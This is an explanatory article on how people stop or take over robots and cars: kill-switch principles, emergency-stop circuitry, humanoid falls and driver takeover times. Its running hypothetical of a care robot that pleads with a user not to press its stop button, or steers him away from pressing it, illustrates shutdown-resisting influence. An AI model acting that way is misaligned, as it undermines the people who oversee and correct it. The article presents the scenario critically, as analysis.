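# Human override of robots and limits on their influence over people

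## What are the two demands, and where do they come from?

The first demand is that a person should be able to stop, correct or take over an autonomous robot. The second is that a robot should influence the choices of people around it as little as its task allows. Roboticists, ethicists and legislators have made both demands, in stronger and weaker forms, as robots have moved from fenced-off areas of factories into homes and hospitals and onto roads.

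Suppose a care robot with a working red stop button on its back helps an elderly man out of his chair every morning. One week, its grip starts to leave bruises. When the man reaches for the button, the robot gently tells him that the pressure is normal, that he nearly fell last month, and that it would miss him. He doesn't press the button. The robot meets the demand for override, because pressing the button would have stopped it. But it fails the demand for limited influence, because it didn't need to plead to stay switched on in order to help him stand.

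### Machines, overrides and the people involved

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts physically, so an automated car is a robot but a stock-trading program is not. Riek and Howard make the same distinction in *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* (2014).

"Autonomy" is a more ambiguous word because it can apply to both robots and people. The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) defines a robot's autonomy as its ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". An annex to the resolution also uses the word for a person's ability to make an informed, "un-coerced" decision about the terms on which they deal with robots. Human override reduces the robot's autonomy, while limits on influence protect the person's.

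An override is any human action that takes precedence over what the robot is doing or about to do. An emergency stop is a deliberate human command that ends hazardous motion and has priority over every other function. In a takeover, active control passes from the machine to a person while the task or motion continues, as when a driver takes the wheel of a car that was steering itself. An intervention is a smaller action, such as pushing a robot arm aside or telling it to use the other cup, after which the robot carries on by itself. A robot that halts because its own sensors detect a hand in its path has not been overridden, though the stop may well prevent an injury.

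The user is the person the robot serves or works beside. The operator runs or supervises it, sometimes from another building. The owner has bought it, and a bystander is anyone else nearby. The man in the chair is a user, the care company may be both owner and operator, and a neighbour who drops in is a bystander. These roles carry different duties. In an example from *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017), a parent who buys a robot to play with a child is an owner whose job is to supervise the user. The person a robot influences might not be the person who can stop it, and someone else may be making money from the arrangement.

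### Forms of influence

Influence is any effect of a robot's behaviour or design on what a person believes, wants or chooses. This definition is broad enough to include the effects of large eyes or a battery light.

The care robot could bear on the man's decision about the button in at least five ways:

- It informs him if its display shows how hard it is gripping and what the safe limit is.
- It persuades him if its voice offers a reason that he can weigh for himself, such as his near fall.
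- It nudges him if the touchscreen has a big green field for "continue" and hides "switch off" two menus down. A nudge changes how the options look, and so predictably shifts choices, without removing any option or changing the incentives much.
- It manipulates him if it bypasses his judgement or exploits a weakness in it. The line about missing him is a fair candidate, if its makers wrote it to keep the machine running.
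- It coerces him physically if it rolls between him and the door, or does not let go of his arm.

Physical coercion sets robots apart from chatbots, and it is the form of influence that a stop button addresses most directly. The boundaries between the other forms are unclear. Philosophers dispute what makes influence manipulative, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the buried menu is a nudge or something worse.

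A robot's design can also influence people before the robot speaks. In lecture slides on companion robots, the roboticist Ronald Arkin (2010) wrote that designers intend people to perceive the robots as alive and form emotional relationships with them, and that they intend to exploit human psychology to achieve this. He remarked that films, advertisements and cartoons are in principle not so different. He answered "unclear" to the question of whether anyone should build a lasting illusion of companionship.

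### From Asimov's robots to the European Parliament

The oldest rule comes from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*, in which robots follow three laws. The second begins, "A robot must obey the orders given it by human beings", but makes an exception for orders that conflict with the first law, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Self-preservation comes third. Taken literally, the second law lets anyone override a robot, including a burglar or a toddler. The exception limits that override, because a robot that predicted its own shutdown would lead to a human being harmed would have to refuse. Asimov's laws do not mention persuasion or deception.

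Working roboticists took up the subject in earnest in the 2000s. EURON, the European Robotics Research Network, funded a workshop in Genoa in 2006. Veruggio (2006), who coordinated the workshop, drew together contributions from more than 50 people in *Roboethics Roadmap*. He disclaimed any authority to declare principles. The roadmap concerns the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, whereas Asimov had written laws for the robots themselves.

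The argument for control is that a robot that learns from experience may behave in ways its designers did not foresee, so "Operators should be able to limit robots autonomy" when nobody can guarantee correct behaviour. On influence, Veruggio listed attachment and a "feeling of subordination towards robots" among the psychological problems of humanoids, and warned that humanoids could become "an extraordinary tool used to control human beings". The technical and legal rules he then recommended for humanoids cover safety, security, traceability, identification and privacy, but not attachment or control over people. For children with robot toys and lonely people in automated homes, he only asks in the roadmap that someone monitor the effects.

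Three years later, Murphy and Woods (2009), a computer scientist and a systems engineer, proposed a direct replacement for Asimov's laws in *Beyond Asimov*. They objected that his laws make the robot the responsible party, although in law the robot is a product and its owner or manufacturer is liable. They also objected that obedience requires an understanding of language that robots lacked, though language models have since weakened this objection. And they disliked the picture of a human superior giving orders to a robot subordinate. Their own second law is "A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles". Under this law, a robot could ignore a hacker completely, or politely ask someone without the necessary authority to have a superior confirm the request.

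Murphy and Woods's third law, the most relevant to takeover, grants a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as its self-protection still allows a "smooth transfer of control to other agents" in keeping with the other two laws. People often copy this law in a shorter form. The version in Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019) omits "to other agents", so it no longer makes clear that someone has to be there to receive control. This mattered to Murphy and Woods, who pointed to decades of research on pilots and autopilots, where rough handovers had contributed to failures. They wanted designers to work out in advance which situations call for a transfer. They did not think that the human should always be able to take control. For example, a pilot may be unable to override the software that keeps an aircraft within its safe limits when there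 is very little time to react. Like Asimov's laws, theirs do not address influence.

A British group met in September 2010 at a retreat of two research councils, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), and the following year put online five rules usually known as the EPSRC principles. Under the fourth, which concerns influence, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and their machine nature should be transparent. Boden and colleagues were concerned that once a user has become attached to a robot toy, the manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs or desires and charge the family for meeting them. The group did not object to the attachment itself, which it thought could comfort people who cannot keep a pet. It wanted anyone who owns or meets a robot to be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*,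 and find out what the robot really is.

The drafters found this the hardest of their rules to put into words. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) called it a step in the right direction that needs a more detailed account of deception. Researchers disagree about what counts as deception. Some hold that building social robots often involves deceiving people, and others doubt that it happens much. Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, criticised the principles' premises, which are flat statements about what robots are and are not. The rule is also narrow. Read strictly, it prohibits a deceptive design only where the design serves to exploit someone vulnerable. As for control, the principles mention an off-switch only in brackets, in the commentary on another rule, as an example of how a designer might respect privacy and similar rights.

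Riek and Howard, a roboticist and a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, put both demands into a single code. It requires robots to have "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", as far as the reasonable aims of a design allow. They also worried that a person used to the automation may be "asleep at the wheel" when they have to take control, so they proposed that automated systems require occasional human input and schedule practice handovers to maintain people's skills.

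Riek and Howard say designers should carefully consider people's tendency to grow attached to robots. They also say that "Humanoid morphology and functionality is permitted only to the extent necessary" for reasonable design objectives. That clause is the nearest thing in these early texts to a rule of minimal influence, because it requires designers to justify a feature that sways people even when the feature deceives nobody. But Riek and Howard thought that some bonding is inevitable whatever shape a robot has, so a less human body removes only part of the effect. The clause is also weak if a robot's objective is companionship, because designers can then easily justify a face and a warm voice.

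The European Parliament's resolution followed in February 2017. It passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the summary in the Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* file. The resolution asked the European Commission to propose legislation and was not itself a law. Both demands appear in a single paragraph. The Parliament thought it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times", and it called for special attention to emotional connections between robots and people, particularly children, the elderly and people with disabilities.

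The annexed "licence for designers" turns this into instructions. Designers should take into account the need not to "harm, injure, deceive or exploit (vulnerable) users", and should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)". The kill switch provision matches Riek and Howard's but is slightly weaker, since their code required such switches to the greatest extent that reasonable design allows, while under the licence they need only be consistent with reasonable design. The annex also adds reversibility, which the earlier texts lack, meaning that users should be able to undo the robot's last action or sequence of actions. By late 2026 the same pairing had reached Chinese policy. New guidelines combine manual intervention with limits on emotional manipulation, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). A draft standard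 described in Stan's *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (2026) would give humanoids a one-click off switch for emotions.

### What the rules leave out

Asimov, like Murphy and Woods, addressed only control. The EPSRC principles address influence and mention control only in a parenthesis. The EURON roadmap, Riek and Howard's code and the Parliament's resolution address both, though the roadmap does so very unevenly. Later lists of principles for AI in general are harder to sort because their labels are misleading. For example, the Council of Europe's 2019 charter on AI in the courts has a principle called "under user control". As Robohub summarizes it, this principle concerns influence, since it calls for users to be well informed and in control of their own choices.

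Most of the rules on influence forbid a particular wrong, usually deception or exploitation. Almost none require less influence as such, and the care robot shows why the difference matters. Suppose its makers delete the line about missing the man and keep only the true statements that he nearly fell and that the nearest human carer is 40 minutes away. The robot repeats them whenever his hand moves toward the button, and he never presses it. Nobody has lied to him, and this could hardly be called exploitation. A rule of minimal influence would still forbid repeating the statements, because the repetition does nothing to help him stand.

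Some robots are meant to influence people. A robot that coaches a stroke patient through daily exercises is useless if it doesn't affect what the patient does. So the limit on influence has to depend on the robot's task, which makes it much harder to write down than a ban on lying. That may be part of why the drafters mostly went no further than that ban.

The omission matters for override as well. The texts that call for a kill switch largely assume a person who wants to use it. Before the man presses the switch, he must notice that something is wrong, judge it serious enough to act on, and be willing to act. Engineers can test what happens after he presses it, but the robot's influence affects these earlier steps. A calm voice explaining that the pressure is normal distorts his judgement of the bruises, and attachment makes him unwilling to act on a judgement he has already reached. Attachment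 can have this effect even if the robot never deceives him. Riek and Howard observed that people in therapy can form bonds with a robot so strong that its removal does them serious harm, which gives a user in that position a genuine reason to leave a faulty machine running.

A sufficiently persuasive robot can make a working stop button useless to the person it has persuaded. The damage mostly doesn't run the other way, since a jammed button does not make a robot more persuasive. Experiments would have to show how often this happens with real robots. The technician's test on delivery day could not have caught the problem, because the technician had not lived with the robot for a year. The neighbour and the operator at the care company haven't either, and either of them might press the button without hesitation if they could reach it.

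## How does an emergency stop work, and why can cutting the power be dangerous?

Suppose the neighbour manages to press the red button on the care robot's back. On most machines, switches, relays and springs then complete the stop within a fraction of a second. Engineers deliberately keep an emergency stop simple because it has to work even when the software has crashed and the person pressing the button doesn't know what the machine is doing.

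The crudest way to stop a robot is to cut its power. This is usually fine for an arm bolted to a factory floor, but a machine that needs power to stay upright can fall and do more harm than the fault that prompted the stop.

### From the button to the brakes

An emergency stop button has a red mushroom-shaped head on a yellow background, large enough to hit with a palm. Behind it are usually two electrical contacts on separate wires, and current flows through both while the robot runs. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart mechanically, so even a contact that has welded shut opens. The loss of current signals the robot to stop, so a cut cable has the same effect as pressing the button.

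The wires lead to a safety relay or, on larger machines, to a safety controller, a small computer that only monitors safety inputs and switches safety outputs. The relay or controller compares the two channels. If only one opens, it still stops the robot and blocks any restart until someone has repaired the fault. Engineers call a circuit like this safety-rated once they have shown that its chance of failing dangerously is below a set limit.

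The relay acts on the drives, the power electronics that feed the motors. To turn a motor, its drive switches current through the windings in a precise pattern, thousands of times a second. A function called safe torque off blocks this pattern, so the motor can't produce force even though the drive still has electricity. Simpler machines disconnect the supply with a heavy switch.

A robot arm can drop when its motors stop producing torque, so its joints usually have brakes that a spring clamps shut and an electromagnet holds open. When the magnet loses current, the spring closes the brake. A separate signal tells the robot's main controller to abandon its motion program so that it doesn't resume the old path later, but the brakes close without waiting for the controller to respond.

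The button then stays down until someone twists or pulls it. Releasing it does not make the machine move. On many machines, they must then press a separate reset button before they can give an ordinary start command.

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stop functions, requires most of this behaviour. The stop takes priority over all other functions in every operating mode. It latches, meaning it stays in force until a person resets it by hand. The reset may allow a restart but must never trigger one, because the person at the button may not see that someone's sleeve is caught in the gripper. The standard also requires designers to treat the emergency stop as a backup to guards and sensors, not a substitute for them.

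### Why the stop bypasses the planning software

An emergency stop should not rely on the software that chooses the robot's actions, even though that would be cheaper, because that software may be the faulty part and may be slow even when it works properly. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, describes systems that carry out one sequence of actions while the model is still computing the next. Designers of such systems have to decide when new information should replace a sequence already under way, and a stop command can't wait for that decision.

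The planning software also keeps changing. If stopping depended on the model, a team that retrains it every week would have to show every week that the new version still stops. A relay avoids this because it stays the same when the model is retrained. The model also has no wire that could hold the brakes open, regardless of what it may have learned about the button.

A mobile robot can't trail a cable, so its operator often carries a wireless pendant. The pendant sends a short coded message many times a second, with a counter and a checksum that let the receiver on the robot reject old or corrupted messages. Each valid message restarts a timer. If the timer runs out, the receiver opens the same safety circuit as the button on the robot. The robot therefore stops if the pendant's battery dies or a steel door blocks the signal, just as it would if someone pressed the stop button.

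The length of the timer is a compromise. A half-second timer tolerates brief interference, but a robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 0.75 m in that time. With a tenth of a second, the robot may halt whenever somebody walks between it and the pendant, and people who have to reset a machine twenty times a shift will look for a way around the stop. A dead wireless pendant also looks like a working one, so ISO 13850 requires measures to prevent confusion, such as a button that lights up only while it works. Radio links are also open to attack. The 2025 revision of the US industrial robot standard includes cyber threats in a robot's safety risk, according to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute.

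### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power:

- **Category 0** removes power from the motors at once. The machine coasts, or its brakes clamp, and nothing controls its path on the way.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine slows down under control, and removes it once the machine has stopped.
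- **Category 2** also slows the machine under control, but leaves the power on afterwards so that the motors can hold position.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and the designer chooses between them by assessing the risks. A fast arm with a heavy load may need category 1, because sudden braking could throw the load.

Category 2 is mostly for ordinary pauses, such as when a worker steps in to load a part. According to ANSI, a related function in the US standard is now called "monitored standstill" instead of "safety-rated monitored stop". The robot stays powered and still while a safety circuit monitors it for movement.

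IEC 60204-1 makes a narrow exception that lets a machine stay powered after a controlled emergency stop if removing the power would create further hazards. A monitor must then check that the machine stays still and, if it moves, remove the power without creating a new hazard. A standing humanoid robot can't meet this last condition, even though the exception otherwise seems to suit it, because there is no safe way to cut its power.

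### Two stops on one robot

Real robots can mix the categories. A team at the University of Bonn built the NimbRo avatar, a robot that a distant operator controls with an exoskeleton and a virtual-reality headset. It won a $10 million competition in 2022. The robot weighs about 140 kg and has two arms on a wheeled base (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023, *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition*).

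The robot's wireless stop makes the arms and head hold their positions but removes power from the wheels, so a person can push the robot out of the way. In IEC 60204-1 terms, this is roughly category 2 for the arms and category 0 for the base. A second button, on the robot itself, cuts battery power, which shuts down all the motors and sensors and the main computer.

The operator's exoskeleton also has two levels of emergency stop. The first holds its arms in place but lets the support crew move them by hand while pressing a button. The second cuts the power, and mechanical brakes lock every joint. The first is useful because the operator is strapped in, and a locked joint can trap an arm as firmly as a powered one. The power cut is needed in case the arm controllers fail, because the first stop depends on them.

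The robot's arms halt themselves when they detect something unsafe, which can happen if the operator merely hits an object at speed. Lenz and colleagues added a program that restarts the arms automatically after such a halt, unless someone has triggered the manual stop.

If the main computer hangs, a separate device reboots it, and the robot resumes operation by itself in under a minute. This automatic restart made sense in a contest where the crew could not intervene without aborting the run. It would be riskier in a living room, where someone might have leaned in to see why the robot froze.

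Either stop leaves the NimbRo robot standing, since it rests on four wheels under a base of 90 by 62 cm.

### How far a robot travels before it stops

The distance a robot covers after something goes wrong has two parts. It moves at full speed while the person reacts and the signal travels, and then it slows down:

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{person}} + t_{\text{signal}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose a robot is moving at a speed of *v* = 1.5 m/s, roughly a brisk walk, and its braking deceleration is *a* = 2 m/s². The person needs 1.0 s to react, and the signal takes another 0.2 s. The robot travels 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 m before braking starts and *v*²/2*a* = 1.5² ÷ 4 ≈ 0.56 m during braking, a total of about 2.36 m.

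The robot covers about three quarters of that distance before the brakes act. If the person takes 2.0 s, the total rises to 3.86 m. Doubling the braking force would shorten the stop by only 0.28 m. Each extra second of doubt adds 1.5 m, and a robot that has just told someone everything is normal could easily cause that much delay.

This is one reason factories don't rely on people to press buttons in time. If a sensor replaced the person and reacted in 0.1 s, the robot would stop within about 1.0 m. ANSI lists "speed and separation monitoring" among the methods for sharing a workspace, in which sensors slow the robot or keep it at a safe distance as a person approaches. The emergency stop remains for cases that no sensor covers.

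### Why a humanoid falls

The calculation assumes a machine that can stop by braking. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans argues that cutting power to a walking humanoid makes it fall, which may be more dangerous than the original hazard. Bivans is the chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells safety controls for mobile machines, so he has a commercial interest in alternatives to cutting power, but his argument is consistent with the physics.

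A walking humanoid repeatedly tips forward and catches itself with the next step, using motors in its hips, knees and ankles. If the power to those motors is cut, the joints fold and the robot falls. Brakes that lock the joints would not solve this, because a robot frozen in mid-stride also topples.

The fall is fast because a small lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(*h*/*g*) seconds, where *h* is the height of the body's centre of mass and *g* is gravitational acceleration. With *h* at 0.9 m, that is every 0.3 s. If the body starts from rest, the lean grows more slowly at first, but 3 degrees still becomes about 40 degrees in one second. Bivans's example is a 150-pound (68 kg) robot. If its centre of mass drops 0.7 m, the fall releases about 470 joules, as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from nearly 5 m.

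Even a controlled stop is hard for a humanoid. If it brakes without taking a step, it pitches over its toes once its deceleration exceeds *g* × *x*/*h*, where *x* is the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to its toes and *h* is the height of its centre of mass. With toes 12 cm ahead, the limit is about 1.3 m/s². To brake at 2 m/s², like the robot in the worked example, a humanoid would have to put a foot at least 18 cm ahead of its centre of mass. A category 1 stop therefore requires a humanoid to balance actively, which it can't do without working sensors and software.

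Cutting the power may not keep the robot further from people than braking would. In the example, a robot that braked would have stopped 2.36 m from where the trouble began. If someone had instead cut the power to a 1.7 m tall humanoid at the moment the brakes engaged, it could have fallen forward and landed with its head about 3.5 m from the same starting point.

### Getting a humanoid down safely

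One remedy is a controlled descent, in which the motors stay on just long enough to fold the legs and lower the body. The robot still ends up on the floor, but it lands with less force, and the software partly controls which way it falls. If the robot is already tipping, it may not have time to do this.

Kneeling is a more orderly way to stop. The robot settles into a pose that is stable without power, and the safety circuit can then cut the supply. This puts the robot in a safe state, where the remaining risk is acceptable, much like a factory arm with its brakes on. Kneeling requires a second or more of continued motion and enough clear floor. A care robot holding a person couldn't simply kneel, and neither could a robot halfway up a flight of stairs.

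Holding position is faster and needs no floor space. A humanoid that stands and balances can keep hold of its load, which matters if that load is a pan of hot oil. But the robot remains powered and may have a fault. Its ankles also make constant small corrections, and a standstill monitor designed for a factory arm could wrongly register these as a failure.

All of these remedies rely on the balance software, which may itself have failed. In 2025 a Unitree H1, a full-size humanoid, thrashed about during a test. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the movements to badly tuned algorithms trying to rebalance the robot. A controlled descent that depended on the same algorithms would have been little use. According to that entry, only a complete power shutdown brought the robot under control. Boing Boing's *humanoid robot goes haywire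 attacks human workers* (2025), apparently about the same event, reports instead that the robot stopped after a worker pulled back the crane it was hanging from, which left it suspended in the air.

The crane works well in a laboratory because a robot on a short enough tether can't fall far when its operators cut the power. For a robot that has to work untethered, a designer could use a category 1 stop with a time limit. The stop would command the robot to kneel, and after perhaps two seconds the safety circuit would cut the power whether or not the robot had finished. The robot would normally kneel in time, but it would fall if its balance controller were broken.

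The remaining remedy is distance, which is the only one that works whatever has gone wrong, but it takes a lot of room. Safety engineers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 m/s. At that speed, an unsuspecting bystander walking toward the robot in the worked example covers another 3.1 m in the 1.95 s before it comes to rest. They would have to start about 5.5 m apart to avoid a collision.

Keeping people at a distance also conflicts with the purpose of humanoids. At a trade show covered by Tech Briefs (2025), Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe by avoiding contact and stopping when a person comes too close, whereas humanoids are valuable because they touch things. She said that "zero" humanoids could safely share a space with people, even without handling the same objects. Agility's robot was working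 in a confined area of the company's booth at the show.

People sometimes try to catch a falling robot. Futurism described a video from February 2026 in which a man, apparently the operator, tried to grab a tipping humanoid and ended up squatting with a bleeding nose. Eren Chen, who shared the footage and claims to work for another robot maker, said the robot had learned in training to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall, and that it kicked the man while trying. If that is right, an emergency stop for a humanoid also has to disable the get-up routine, so that a robot that has gone down after a stop stays down until someone deliberately restarts it.

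### The standard for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots, including humanoids, that have "actively controlled stability", meaning they fall over if their controllers stop working. It is a type C standard, which sets detailed requirements for one class of machine and can depart from general standards such as ISO 13850. It was still under development in 2025, according to Tech Briefs. The leaders of the US delegation were Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics and Kevin Reese of Agility Robotics, whose companies both build legged robots, and Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an industry group. Reese is also the project leader.

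People in the field have publicly raised different concerns about emergency stops. Wise complained that the humanoid industry was "silent with regards to safety" and lacked even the easy big red button that stops a robot. Bivans, who sits on the US expert group that advises ISO on robot safety, thinks the existing rules rely too heavily on hard stops. He also thinks safety systems restrict useful work by assuming a worst case that rarely occurs.

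Bivans proposes layers of safety measures, with a hard stop as a rare last resort. The robot would first slow down or change its path, using a running estimate of risk based on its speed, floor friction and the height of its centre of mass. It would also request permission from a site-wide controller before entering an area, and slow down automatically if the area became crowded.

The two positions are partly compatible, since a robot could have a red button and seldom need it. They differ on how much the emergency stop itself may depend on software that interprets the situation. Bivans is right that a humanoid needs to know its own posture to stop well, but software that judges context can judge it wrongly, and engineers made the safety circuit separate so that a person's safety wouldn't depend on such judgements. He also wants safety to become a "networked utility", which would add a radio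 link and a central server to the things that can fail. The upper layers of the safety system could reasonably interpret context, but the bottom layer should stay simple enough to test exhaustively, even if that means present humanoids fall when stopped.

### Where to put the stop control

On 7 September 2026, in the Chinese city of Shaoxing, a humanoid robot kicked a remote control out of its operator's hand and narrowly missed him with a second kick. RT en Español, a Russian state outlet, gives the date in *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) and reports that the man was unhurt. It says the developers blamed either faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor.

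*Κίνα* (Ζώταλη, 2026), a HuffPost Greece article, gives the fullest description of the footage. A laboratory motion test had apparently just begun when the robot, which the article attributes to Unitree, started a series of spinning kicks. Some passed very close to the man's face before he backed away.

The reports disagree on details. Ζώταλη writes that the robot struck the engineer's phone, although a social media post embedded in the article calls the object a remote. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Çin'de insansı robot geliştiricisine saldırdı* (Yıldız, 2026) calls the event a demonstration and adds that the robot finished with a martial-arts bow. A recorded routine that started at the wrong moment would explain the bow at least as well as a bad sensor would. In that case,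 the robot would have stopped because the routine ended, not because anyone stopped it.

Most accounts agree that the object was a remote. If it carried the only stop control, the robot took away the operator's means of overriding it. This didn't require any intent on the robot's part, because he was standing within reach of its legs. The H1 case was similar. According to the OECD entry, the flailing robot knocked over the computer that controlled it.

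A wireless timer might not have helped in Shaoxing, because a remote that lands intact across the room keeps sending messages, and the receiver cannot detect that nobody is holding it. Industrial robot pendants deal with this through an enabling switch, which the operator must keep squeezed to a middle position for the robot to move. The robot stops if the operator lets go or clenches the switch in fright. With such a switch, the first kick would have triggered the stop.

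But a stop that cut the power would have dropped the robot within a metre or so of the man. A button on the robot's body would have been no better, because he would have had to come within range of its kicks to press it. The care robot's button has the same weakness, since the man it is lifting can't reach the robot's back. When a humanoid is being tested, it is sensible to give the stop control to a second person who stands beyond the reach of a kick or fall and whose only job is to watch.

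## How can a person take over a machine that is still moving?

The colleague who watches a humanoid test only has to end the motion, but some machines can't safely stop partway through a task, so someone has to take control while they are still moving. A car that stops dead in the middle lane of a motorway may be hit from behind, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. If a care robot freezes halfway through lifting a man, he is left hanging in its arms.

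A person needs to know more to take over a moving machine than to stop it. Anyone can press a stop button without knowing what the machine was doing, but a driver who takes the wheel at speed has to know which lane the car is in, what is beside it and why the automation is disengaging.

### The steps and the distance they use up

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides a driver's takeover into stages that fit most other machines too. The driver notices a warning or a hazard, works out what it means, decides what to do, moves hands and feet to the controls, and then steers or brakes. The driver then has to stabilise the car, since a sharp first swerve can be as dangerous as the obstacle.

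At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a warning 10 s before the car reaches roadworks gives the driver 300 m. Suppose she needs 2 s to look up from her phone, 2 s to understand that the roadworks block her lane, 1 s to decide to move left, 1 s to reach the controls and 3 s to settle the car in the new lane. These steps take 9 s, during which the car travels 270 m.

She may still be too late, because the car has to be under control some way before the roadworks. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* gives a simple test for this:

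$$T_1 + T_2 + T_3 \le \frac{d_{\text{hazard}} - d_{\text{safe}}}{v}$$

*T*₁ is the time to react, *T*₂ the time to take hold of the controls and *T*₃ the time to stabilise. On the right, *d*_hazard is the distance to the hazard, *d*_safe is the gap the car must keep from it, and *v* is the speed. With a 60 m gap, the driver has (300 − 60) ÷ 30 = 8 s but needs 9 s. In the proposed design, a car that predicts such a shortfall escalates its warning and starts to brake or steady itself at the same time.

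### What driving studies found

Most measurements of takeovers come from cars, and they cover two levels of automation on the scale published by the engineering body SAE. In a Level 2 car, the system steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watching the road. In a Level 3 car, the driver may look away, and the system must issue a takeover request when it reaches its limits.

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of both kinds, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. The overall average was 2.72 s, and the averages from single experiments ran from 0.69 s to 19.79 s. They also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies, which gives a better idea of what causes the delay:

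| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request (five or fewer studies) | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road (five or fewer studies) | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a purely visual warning (five or fewer studies) | −1.41 s |

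People also took 1.35 s longer to respond when they had a longer time budget, so some slow responses came from people who could have responded faster but weren't in a hurry.

The 2.72 s figure is easy to misuse. It covers only the time until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button, and does not measure how well the driver then drives. It is also an average of averages from 129 studies, only five of which used a real car. Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out in their summer school slides, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that individual drivers could have taken much longer and that collisions come from the outliers.

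Eriksson and Stanton had made the same criticism of averages two years before the meta-analysis. They put 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take over when nothing was wrong. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, a car travels about 800 m in 25.7 seconds. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reported that a second task made drivers' responses slower and more variable. Because the requests were not urgent, the slowest response shows how long a driver may take when there is no danger, not how long a frightened driver needs.

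More recent work has mostly shifted from the average takeover time to the margin around it. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommended warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. When they subtracted the takeover times measured in the same experiments, an average of 6 seconds remained, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. On these figures, a driver needs more than twice as long after first touching the controls as it takes to reach them.

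In one experiment in their review, young drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.61 s to begin taking over, with a standard deviation of 1.79 s. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for human response times, about one driver in a hundred would have needed more than 9.6 s to begin, by which time a 10-second warning would be nearly over.

Longer warnings only partly solve the problem. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve as the budget grows past the driver's takeover time and then get worse, partly because a driver who sees no hazard may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. They favour an adaptive budget equal to the predicted takeover time for the particular driver and situation, plus a buffer. The prediction is the least reliable part because measures of what the driver has understood are still experimental, although cameras and pedal sensors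 can detect whether the driver is looking at the road with a foot ready.

Taking over is hardest for a person who has been asleep. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, told 24 people to sleep no more than four hours the night before, then had them nap in a reclining simulator seat for up to an hour. A voice woke them 30 seconds before they had to take over. The drivers made more errors after deeper sleep. Their brain activity was still partly that of sleep, but their hearts were beating faster than usual, which the researchers attribute to stress. A sensor that treated a fast pulse as a sign of alertness would wrongly classify these drivers as alert. Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty, but no car could give a driver that much warning.

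### What happens on real roads

Level 2 cars may give no usable warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a crash in October 2022 in which a car took a motorway exit under automated control, failed to slow for the bend, and switched its assistance off without an alert. The driver reacted just before hitting the guardrail. The team then tested two Level 2 models on a track, driving them towards a similar bend and stationary obstacles. Neither car issued a takeover request. Some lane warnings came about half a second before the car left its lane, but the team concluded that a driver needs at least 1.87 s to take over steering and 4.12 s to take over braking. Those times come from tests with two experienced drivers who knew what was coming, so they are probably too short for anyone else.

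*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) has by far the largest set of real takeovers. The recordings come from 364 drivers, many of them volunteers who had installed open-source driving software, so they may be keener on automation than most drivers. The researchers kept 6,206 of 16,446 clips, excluding those in which the driver was simply turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light. Of the takeovers with braking or steering, 65.6% began while the automation was still on.

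The main result concerns time to collision, which is the gap to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead at the handover, when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 s after the handover.

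That sounds like bad driving, but the geometry explains part of it. With a gap *s*, a closing speed *c* and a relative braking rate *b*, the time to collision changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\text{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

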